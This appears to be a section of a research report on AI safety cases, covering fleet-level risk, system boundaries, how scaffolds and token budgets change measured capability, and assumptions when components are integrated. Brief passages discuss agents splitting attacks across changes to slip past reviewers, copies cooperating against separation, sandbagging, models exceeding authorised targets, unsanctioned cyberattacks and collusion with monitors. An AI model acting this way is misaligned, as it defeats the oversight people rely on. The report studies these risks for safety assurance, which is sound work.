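Deciding which parts the system includes doesn't settle how many copies the claim covers. It could cover one session (a single task or conversation), one instance (a running copy of the system) or the whole fleet.

RobotCorp's claim doesn't specify how many copies of the system may run. It refers to the company's "instance", by which Barrett and colleagues mean a configuration with a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. Fifty engineers could each run a copy of the same configuration. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the number matters, since they propose testing the decision-maker's understanding by having them predict what would change if RobotCorp added a second instance.

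A fleet can be far more likely to cause a severe harm than a single instance. If each of a million instances has a 10^-7 chance per year of causing the harm, and they fail independently, the fleet has about a 9.5% chance per year of causing it at least once, using the formula 1 − (1 − q)^n from Clymer and colleagues. To keep the whole fleet at 10^-7, the developer would have to reduce each instance's chance to about 10^-13 per year, or about 10^-16 per session if each instance handled 1,000 sessions a year.

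However, it is doubtful that copies with the same weights fail independently, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case list this correlation among the ways in which AI systems differ from human staff. If each copy keeps its 10^-7 chance of failure per year, the fleet's chance of at least one failure can be anything from 10^-7, if all the copies always fail together, to 10%, if no two ever fail in the same year. The 9.5% for independent copies is near the top of that range, so correlation of this kind makes a year with any failure less likely. Correlation does not change the expected number of failures, which is 0.1 per year. If the copies were perfectly correlated, the fleet would fail about once in ten million years, and all million copies would then fail at once.

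A more realistic kind of correlation comes from the developer's uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer is 99% sure the model has no relevant flaw, and that a flaw would give each instance a 10^-5 chance per year of causing the harm. The average per instance is again 10^-7. The fleet has about a 1% chance of at least one failure in the first year, but if the flaw is real, the developer should expect about ten failures every year until someone fixes it.

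Correlation also affects how much harm a fleet can do. Suppose an accounting agent has a fault that loses $1,000 wherever it occurs. No single copy could approach a $1 billion threshold, so a safety case for one instance could correctly put the probability of severe harm at zero. But if a million copies make the same mistake at the same time, the loss is $1 billion. No formula that starts from one instance's probability of severe harm can predict this, because that probability is zero.

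Copies may also cooperate. Lu and Bengio describe an incident in which OpenAI meant agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared software service and divided tasks among themselves.

Sessions are also connected, because an agent can build an attack from several changes that each look harmless. RobotCorp therefore plans to analyse the agent's whole history of contributions, and its proposed tests spread planted attacks over two to five separate changes. If the company ran several copies of the agent, it would have to analyse their histories together, because two copies could each contribute half of an attack.

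The largest fleet includes every customer using the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies like RobotCorp use it, and each just meets its target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. If their failures are independent, there is again about a 9.5% chance that at least one company causes such harm in that period. RobotCorp's decision-maker lists industry-wide harm as only partly understood and judges that the company's own decision doesn't depend on it. That is reasonable for one customer, but the supplier can't dismiss the matter as easily because it has a relationship with all of them.

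### How wide should the boundary be?

A narrow boundary makes testing much easier. A laboratory can keep one version of a model unchanged, give it the same tasks many times and publish the results for others to repeat. The evidence can also be reused, since many customers may build on the same model. The drawback is that the tests leave out the model's interactions with memory, tools and people, which may be what causes the harm.

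A developer can also use a narrow boundary to avoid awkward facts. Barrett and colleagues include this question in their list of prompts for finding doubts: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" For example, moving a badly designed permission system into "the environment" would make the developer's argument tidier without changing the risk.

RobotCorp's experience is a good argument for defining the assured system broadly. The company first considered deploying Gemini 2.5 for general use but couldn't make a safety case for that use. It then restricted the agent to product developers and extended the assured system to include the software development process, the way the organisation learns from problems, and the robots themselves. Although this may have given the company more to prove, it also gave it more places to stop an error. For example, a robot arm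 that physically can't press hard enough to injure someone is valuable even if little is known about the model.

The wider argument still lacks evidence, though. Barrett and colleagues mark the evidence for RobotCorp's new code checks as not yet gathered, and the decision has narrowed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. Some of the missing evidence will be hard to get even with ample funding. A test can measure how many planted faults a reviewer catches in an afternoon, but it is much harder to predict how carefully the same person will read the agent's thousandth change with a deadline approaching.

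It is also unclear how far the assured system should extend. *Keeping an Eye on AI* places human oversight within layers of management, organisations, regulators and government. Each can affect safety, but a developer could not realistically assure its own regulator. Even a much narrower system can involve several companies. One firm may supply the model, another the scaffolding and a third the servers, while a fourth employs the people who review the work. Each can change its part without consulting the others, and none has all the evidence.

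Lu and Bengio treat the assurance boundary as relative. The assured system may be a model alone or an agent with its own scaffolding and guardrails, and once someone has assured it together with its controls, the combination can become a component of a larger system. A narrow safety case can therefore form part of a wider one. The conditions in the narrow case then have to become claims in the wider one. If a supplier shows that its agent can't carry out a certain attack as long as it has no internet access, the customer has to prove that the agent has none.

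Other industries already exchange this kind of information. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, a component comes with a safety manual. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a car part before anyone knows which car it will go into, as long as the supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used. The railway standard EN 50129 calls these assumptions safety-related application conditions. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply similar conditions with their models, along with an analysis of how the model can fail and test results tied to an identified version. The test results would help RobotCorp judge how capable an adversary it should prepare for.

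Such documents would still not cover interactions between parts. A supplier can't anticipate every scaffold and permission its customers will choose, and two parts that are each safe under their own conditions may be dangerous together. The customer has to look for dangerous combinations in the assembled system. According to Barrett and colleagues, customers currently have to do this without a safety case for the model, because frontier developers don't provide one for them to build on.

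## How much do scaffolding, tools and memory change what a model can do?

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of machine intelligence, reported that the same trained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. In other experiments that held the model fixed and changed its surroundings, one model's score nearly tripled and another's fell by nine percentage points.

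### One model, two harnesses

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and apply what it learned to harder levels. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra won.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does not add tools such as code execution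 or web search unless it declares them. The main difference between the harnesses is therefore how much of its earlier thinking the model still has when it chooses its next move.

Astra's two best-known scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. It scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings.

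| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

From low effort upwards, the gap narrows as Astra reasons more, so extra reasoning apparently makes up for some of the lost context, though never all of it. The Provider Adapter, the better configuration, was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, and the dip at low effort suggests that individual figures are noisy. But a gap of at least 35 points at all six settings is unlikely to be due to chance.

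The gap can't be progress over time, because both scores belong to the same model and ARC Prize published them together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people nevertheless read it that way, as a comparison spread between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored with the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison and corrected it. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The remaining 37 points came from changing the harness.

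OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both changes, Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments a model produces). OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change, and it has an obvious interest in blaming low scores on the harness. ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the finding more credible.

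The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize wants to compare models under equal conditions and believes that a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface. OpenAI wants tests to match how people use its models in its products. A safety case is about a particular deployment, so the score from the harness the developer will use is more informative.

### Different scaffolds, same tasks

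An early review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), covered published work on improving models after their main training. It expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques had the same effect as more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. But the review included no new experiments, and some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, change the model itself as well as its surroundings. Researchers have since tested the same models with different scaffolds and found that a scaffold can improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

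The largest set of comparisons comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts in total. On two benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for that benchmark with a generalist scaffold that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The specialist scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On a web-browsing benchmark with two specialist scaffolds, Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other.

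Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the same leaderboard and consider the evidence for specialist scaffolds tentative, because the comparison involves only one generalist scaffold and many of the specialists are quite general in design.

A change of scaffold later had a larger effect on CORE-Bench Hard. According to *CORE-Bench is solved*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the percentages represent small numbers of tasks.

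| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 scored higher than the newer Opus 4.5, but with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 solved almost twice as many tasks as Opus 4.1. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The team says it doesn't know the reason. It also corrected some grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The fair comparison is still between 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code, because the CORE-Agent score did not get the same correction. Each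 of these figures comes from a single run, according to the benchmark's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The four tasks that Opus 4.1 lost in the switch to Claude Code could therefore easily be luck, though the 16 that Opus 4.5 gained probably aren't.

The gain from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not appear when METR tested the pairing on its own tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two products with METR's default scaffolds, using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither product seemed to do better, although METR's scaffolds are not elaborate. In the simpler of the two it describes, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. The size of a scaffold's effect therefore depends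 on the tasks and on the scaffold it replaces. Claude Code may have helped Opus 4.5 mostly because CORE-Agent had limited the model's performance.

Scaffolds sometimes introduce obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues examined agent logs from three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On one benchmark, the task instructions were to return a blank answer if the information couldn't be found, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an answer.

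A scaffold can also contain so much human knowledge of a task that the score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A developer who measures a scaffold's benefit on familiar tasks could badly overestimate its benefit on unfamiliar ones.

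### Rankings and scores

To find out how far scaffolds disagree, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts from the same leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) They split the variation in results into parts, including differences between models that persist whatever the scaffold, and differences that arise because a particular model suits a particular scaffold. From these they calculate an *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. When the number of tasks is large, it is approximately

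V(model) / (V(model) + V(match))

where V(model) is the variance due to persistent differences and V(match) is the variance due to how well models and scaffolds fit together. A value of 1 means that the scaffold makes no difference to the ranking.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 for the web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.15, the variance from how well each model suits its scaffold is more than five times the variance from the models themselves. The 0.15 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and many combinations were missing. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks, because each new task would repeat the same few pairings of models and scaffolds.

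Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, were more reliable than rankings of models alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliability was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A test that gives good evidence about a system can therefore give poor evidence about the model inside it.

CORE-Bench Hard had the most stable rankings of the nine, yet Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on it from a change of scaffold. Both can be true because a weak model tends to stay below a strong one whatever the scaffold, so most of the order holds even when individual scores change a lot. Hardy and colleagues warn that a reliable ranking doesn't imply a reliable score, and mention capability thresholds as a case where the score itself matters. If a threshold is a level of ability, a model may reach it with one scaffold and miss it with another, and its developer can't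 tell which from the model's rank.

### Tools and memory

The effect of tools alone is harder to establish because most comparisons change several things at once. Claude Code, for example, differs from CORE-Agent in its prompts and control logic as well as its tools. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that learns the rules of unknown games by writing programs, comes closer to a controlled test. It compares the same base model in three settings: ARC-AGI-3's basic harness, which provides no extra tools; the model developer's coding product, which lets the agent keep lasting notes and run code; and the Schema system. The paper concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments, but only with the right harness. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the coding product adds notes and code execution together.

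ARC Prize also gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code, in a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict where patrols would move, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize gives no score for this setup and stresses that any result would reflect the model and its tools together. Because an agent that can run code can make itself new tools, a list of what the system contains may be out of date soon after deployment.

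As for memory, the two ARC-AGI-3 experiments show a large benefit from keeping more context within a single game. *Schema* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.8 revised its program to identify the active piece. The new version predicted the current level better, but the share of the agent's past observations that it could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Schema has a "certification" step that is meant to guard against this kind of loss, and its final program reproduced 99.6% of the history. This is one game, and the figures measure the program's accuracy rather than the agent's score, but they suggest that besides storing more information, the scaffold has to make the model take account of it.

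None of these experiments measured memory that lasts from one task to the next, which was the worry in the RobotCorp example, where a coding agent learns about a codebase and its reviewers over months. The results within a game suggest that such memory would help the agent, but they don't show how much. It could even hurt, because OpenAI notes that a fuller context can slightly impair a model's performance, and an agent could store a mistaken belief and rely on it for weeks.

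### Larger budgets

A fixed model can also do more if it works for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this effect in cyberattacks, so its results are more relevant to severe harm than scores on puzzle games.

In one study, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on attacking two simulated targets, a corporate network (32 steps) and an industrial control system (seven steps). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Getting this benefit took no particular skill, only the money for more tokens. Newer models made a bigger difference. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest.

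AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to shorter cyber tasks and to public benchmarks. Agents solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. For the most capable models, the time horizon (the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with 80% reliability) rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because it comes from fitting a curve to tasks near the upper limit of AISI's collection. Elsewhere, AISI says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often on these tasks that it can't calculate time horizons.

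A fixed token budget is most likely to hide a model's ability on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. The simulated corporate attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure even if the model could have completed the attack with a larger budget.

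Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. AISI and Irregular, a security company, both found this on cyber tasks, although Irregular limited the number of turns rather than tokens. A developer who assumes this year's model will gain only as much from a larger budget as last year's did may therefore underestimate the gain. The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when AISI used the 50-million-token budget.

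An agent can use a larger token budget for one long attempt or many short ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a system in an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, it could make 20 attempts. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but in a real network one might set off an alarm, so the gain from repeated attempts could be much smaller against an alert defender. A gain from one long attempt might carry over better to real networks.

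More reasoning doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did no better in 21 of them. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to, because the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI gave agents millions of tokens to act, see what happened and correct their mistakes. AISI also found that on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, for example by running a program, and does little where they get weak or no feedback.

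### Ability, inclination and reach

These figures are all success rates, which can rise because the system has become more capable, is more inclined to act, or can reach more things. A safety case has to distinguish these causes because each calls for a different remedy.

Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves is a fairly clear case of added ability, because Astra was trying to win with both harnesses and neither gave it access to anything outside the games.

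The prompt can change a system's inclination without changing its ability. On a benchmark that instructs agents not to guess, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. This lowered its score, but a small change to the prompt might have recovered those answers. Similarly, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability may only mean that the model was reluctant under that prompt.

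A more capable model can also be less inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will do so when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable Astra never did. Yet AISI reports that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two evaluations put the models in different situations, so both results may be right. Because they compare models, they don't measure how a scaffold affects inclination, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way in different settings.

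Reach depends mainly on tools and permissions. Some agents on the leaderboard booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that requires only access to a payment form. Such an error may not show in the score, because web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details. Reach can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In eight cases, agents with internet access found the benchmark's answers online.

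### From general benchmarks to a particular danger

Changing the scaffolding, tools or memory around a fixed model lowered Opus 4.1's score by nine points, made little difference to Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, and added about 36 points each for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench and Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort. These effects vary too much for their average to be a useful correction factor, so a developer can't, for example, take a bare model's score on a stealth test and add 20 points for scaffolding.

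Of the dangerous capabilities discussed here, only cyberattacks have been measured substantially, and those measurements mostly concern token budgets rather than scaffolds, tools or memory. AISI's explanation about feedback suggests that extra tokens might help less with stealth. An agent that writes an exploit can run it to see whether it works, whereas an agent that tries to hide something from a monitor may never find out whether the monitor noticed. But a memory of which changes reviewers had rejected would provide that feedback. Either guess could be wrong, and only a test of stealth with the deployed scaffold and memory could settle the question.

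Such a test also needs a sensible rule for when to stop raising the budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it does, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but a developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a capability needs an upper bound.

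## Can evidence about a bare model support a claim about a deployed system?

An upper bound on what a model can do helps a safety case only if it still applies after someone changes the system around the model. Suppose testers give a model the best scaffold they can build, with a command line, lasting memory and a large token budget. They switch off its filters and find that it can't break into a well-defended company network. The same model in a customer's plain chatbot can't do it either, because the stronger system could do anything the chatbot can. But if they had tested only the chatbot, they would have learned very little about the stronger system from its failure.

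### Which inferences hold

| Evidence | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a task in the strongest realistic configuration | It can't do the task in a weaker one | Yes, if the stronger configuration can do everything the weaker one can |
| The bare model can't do a task | The deployed system can't do it | No |
| The bare model can do a task | The deployed system will do it | No; filters, permissions or the model's own inclinations may prevent it |
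| A filter or permission stops a hosted system from doing a task | The model is safe if someone releases or steals its weights | No |
| A model refuses a harmful request | Models that other people build from it will refuse too | No |
| A system makes no dangerous mistakes in its strongest configuration | It makes none in a weaker one | No |

Adding parts to a system can cause it to lose abilities. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, solved fewer benchmark tasks after researchers moved it to Claude Code. Testers therefore have to try several scaffolds and count the best result on each task.

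The strongest configuration also has to include at least as much access as the deployed one. An agent that fails to break into a hospital's database during a test can still delete the records if the hospital gives it the password.

The inference from a stronger configuration to a weaker one doesn't hold for accidents, because a less capable system usually makes more mistakes. A coding agent that can read only a few files at a time may break a safety check that a better-equipped agent would have noticed. Tests of the strongest configuration can therefore support a claim about attacks or scheming in a weaker one, since these take skill, but not a claim about honest mistakes. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker that set aside a quarter of its tolerable risk for mistakes, would have to test for them in the configuration it uses.

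Filters, monitors and access rules usually run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them. Refusals trained into the model are copied with the weights, but a new owner can train them away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that in two families of open models, the gap in dangerous capability between versions with and without safeguards was wider for larger models, although it used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties don't automatically transfer to derivatives, and proposes a checklist that includes whether the developer tested for safety again after further training.

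A safety case for a hosted model that relies on filters must therefore also argue that nobody will steal the weights. If the developer plans to release the weights, the filters are irrelevant, and "the strongest realistic configuration" must include extra training by someone who wants the model to cause harm.

### Strong tests with a margin

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, for instance with better prompts, more tools or extra training. Even a skilled team's best result is only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, so the developer has to add a margin for what the testers missed and for later improvements.

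The one-year buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is such a margin. It covers better prompts and scaffolds, as well as additional training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. The developer would support the buffer with a forecast based on past trends. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a margin that Google DeepMind uses. The company sets an alert threshold for each capability threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the capability threshold.

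A margin is large enough if the following holds for as long as the safety case does:

*measured ability + ability the testers missed + later gains < ability needed to cause the harm*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm requires a cyberattack that would take an expert 20 hours, and that in tests the model can complete tasks that would take an expert 5 hours. The margin is two doublings. If better scaffolds double the model's task length every eight months, the margin lasts 16 months. In general, it lasts d × log₂(h/m), where h is the task length needed for the harm, m is the measured task length, and d is the doubling time.

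The calculation is only as accurate as m. If the testers cut each attempt short, they may have missed much of the model's ability. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone increased the time horizon of the most capable models by almost three doublings. A gain that large would use up the whole margin on the first day, before anyone had improved a scaffold. Testers may also miss an ability because the model deliberately underperforms. They can't work out from low scores how large a margin this requires, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

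The ability needed for the harm, h, is just as important, and a developer can't estimate it without defining the harm. The developer also shouldn't set h at the level where a model usually succeeds, because a model that completes the 20-hour attack one time in a hundred may already be too dangerous if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

Later gains are hard to forecast because they can reinforce each other. For example, lasting memory may add little until someone writes a scaffold that uses it well. The allowance for additional training in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is also hard to interpret, because 10% more compute can have a small or large effect depending on what the model learns.

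Someone also has to notice when the margin has run out and be able to act. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access while it writes a new safety case, but no developer can recall weights it has released. The margin for a released model would have to cover every improvement for as long as people use the model, and nobody can forecast improvements that far ahead.

A margin for ability doesn't protect against new permissions, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control can weaken without an increase in ability, for instance because nobody has tested a safeguard with the permissions the deployed system has. It adds that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability. A developer can honestly use a margin if it keeps the system's access fixed or tests again before extending that access.

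### Assurance under written assumptions

When a supplier assures a car part without knowing which car it will go into, ISO 26262 calls the part a "safety element out of context". The process works roughly like this:

1. The supplier imagines a typical use and writes down its assumptions. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, separates assumptions of use, such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions about the environment, such as interfaces and electrical characteristics.
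2. The supplier derives safety requirements from the imagined use, analyses how the part could fail, and shows that it meets the requirements under the assumed conditions.
3. The supplier delivers the part with a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test it.
4. The car maker checks the assumptions against its own design. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a chip maker's safety manual, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all of them. If an assumption doesn't fit, according to the chip maker Renesas, the engineers start an impact analysis.

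The supplier claims only that the part will behave as specified if the assumptions hold, not that it is safe in every car. The car maker shows that the assumptions hold in its car and can then rely on the specified behaviour. This makes the inference from part to whole valid, but only for that behaviour. The car maker still has to show that a part behaving as specified is enough to keep the car safe.

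The method is harder to apply than it looks. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a flat electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have one of these motors on the rear axle or one for each rear wheel, and either design might also have one for each front wheel. They found that analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design.

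The motor had four layouts, but nobody could list all the uses of a language model. A supplier can make the task manageable by stating narrow assumptions, but this excludes many customers. A customer could easily check some assumptions, such as that the agent has no internet access or keeps no memory between tasks, but others would be much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that a developer who relies on automated monitoring may need to assume that the model's written reasoning is faithful to its actual reasoning, and that the model and the monitor don't collude. A robot maker has no practical way to verify either. Developers would have to supply evidence for such assumptions themselves, rather than pass them on to customers.

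ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, puts more emphasis on the whole system. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it defines an AI system as an element that contains one or more AI components, and it assigns AI-related safety requirements to the system. A conventional program that prepares the data still comes under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. Engineers therefore need to classify each component before they can tell which rules apply to it.

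### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the system from Ariane 4, where it had worked, with practically the same software.

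One function in the software aligned the system before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function, but the engineers left it in so that both rockets would have the same software.

The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large to convert. The software then shut down the processor, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit had the same hardware and software, and it had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data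 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that didn't exist.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". The horizontal velocity variable did stay within its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. If the variable grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would have needed a margin of more than fivefold to be safe on Ariane 5.

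Nobody compared the old margin with Ariane 5's trajectory. The unit's specification stated no limits on its use, and the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but not with the trajectory. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified already.

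The inquiry board accepted that the reasons for this change were technically valid, but it saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for the new rocket. It found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. Its recommendations included making all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit, checking the software's implicit assumptions against those restrictions, and adding trajectory data to specifications and tests.

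A model's good record as a chatbot, however long, is similarly weak evidence about the same model as an agent. But the assumption that failed on Ariane 5 was easier to check than those about a frontier model, because it concerned the range of a single number and the engineers had the trajectory data. Nobody can look up the range of inputs that a language model will get from a codebase, a memory store and a thousand users. Writing down the assumptions would probably have prevented the rocket's failure, but for an AI agent it would catch only the problems that somebody could describe beforehand.

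### Is safety a property of the model?

In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether a model is safe by studying the model alone, without specifying the context in which it will be used.

Their main example is phishing, where criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

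Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still see some use in training models to refuse requests. Their argument is mainly about misuse, though they think it also applies, less strongly, to accidents and other failures.

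Engineers who work on conventional systems reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. A safety case for the robot alone would miss the risks and controls specific to each setting. In the care home, the robot has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they start work.

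The limits of formal proof also support this side. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for systems with mathematical safety guarantees, distinguishes a system's outputs from their outcomes and notes that without a model of the world, people can only verify how the outputs relate to the inputs. They could verify that a model never outputs a certain type of command, but not that nobody dies, because that also depends on what happens to the output.

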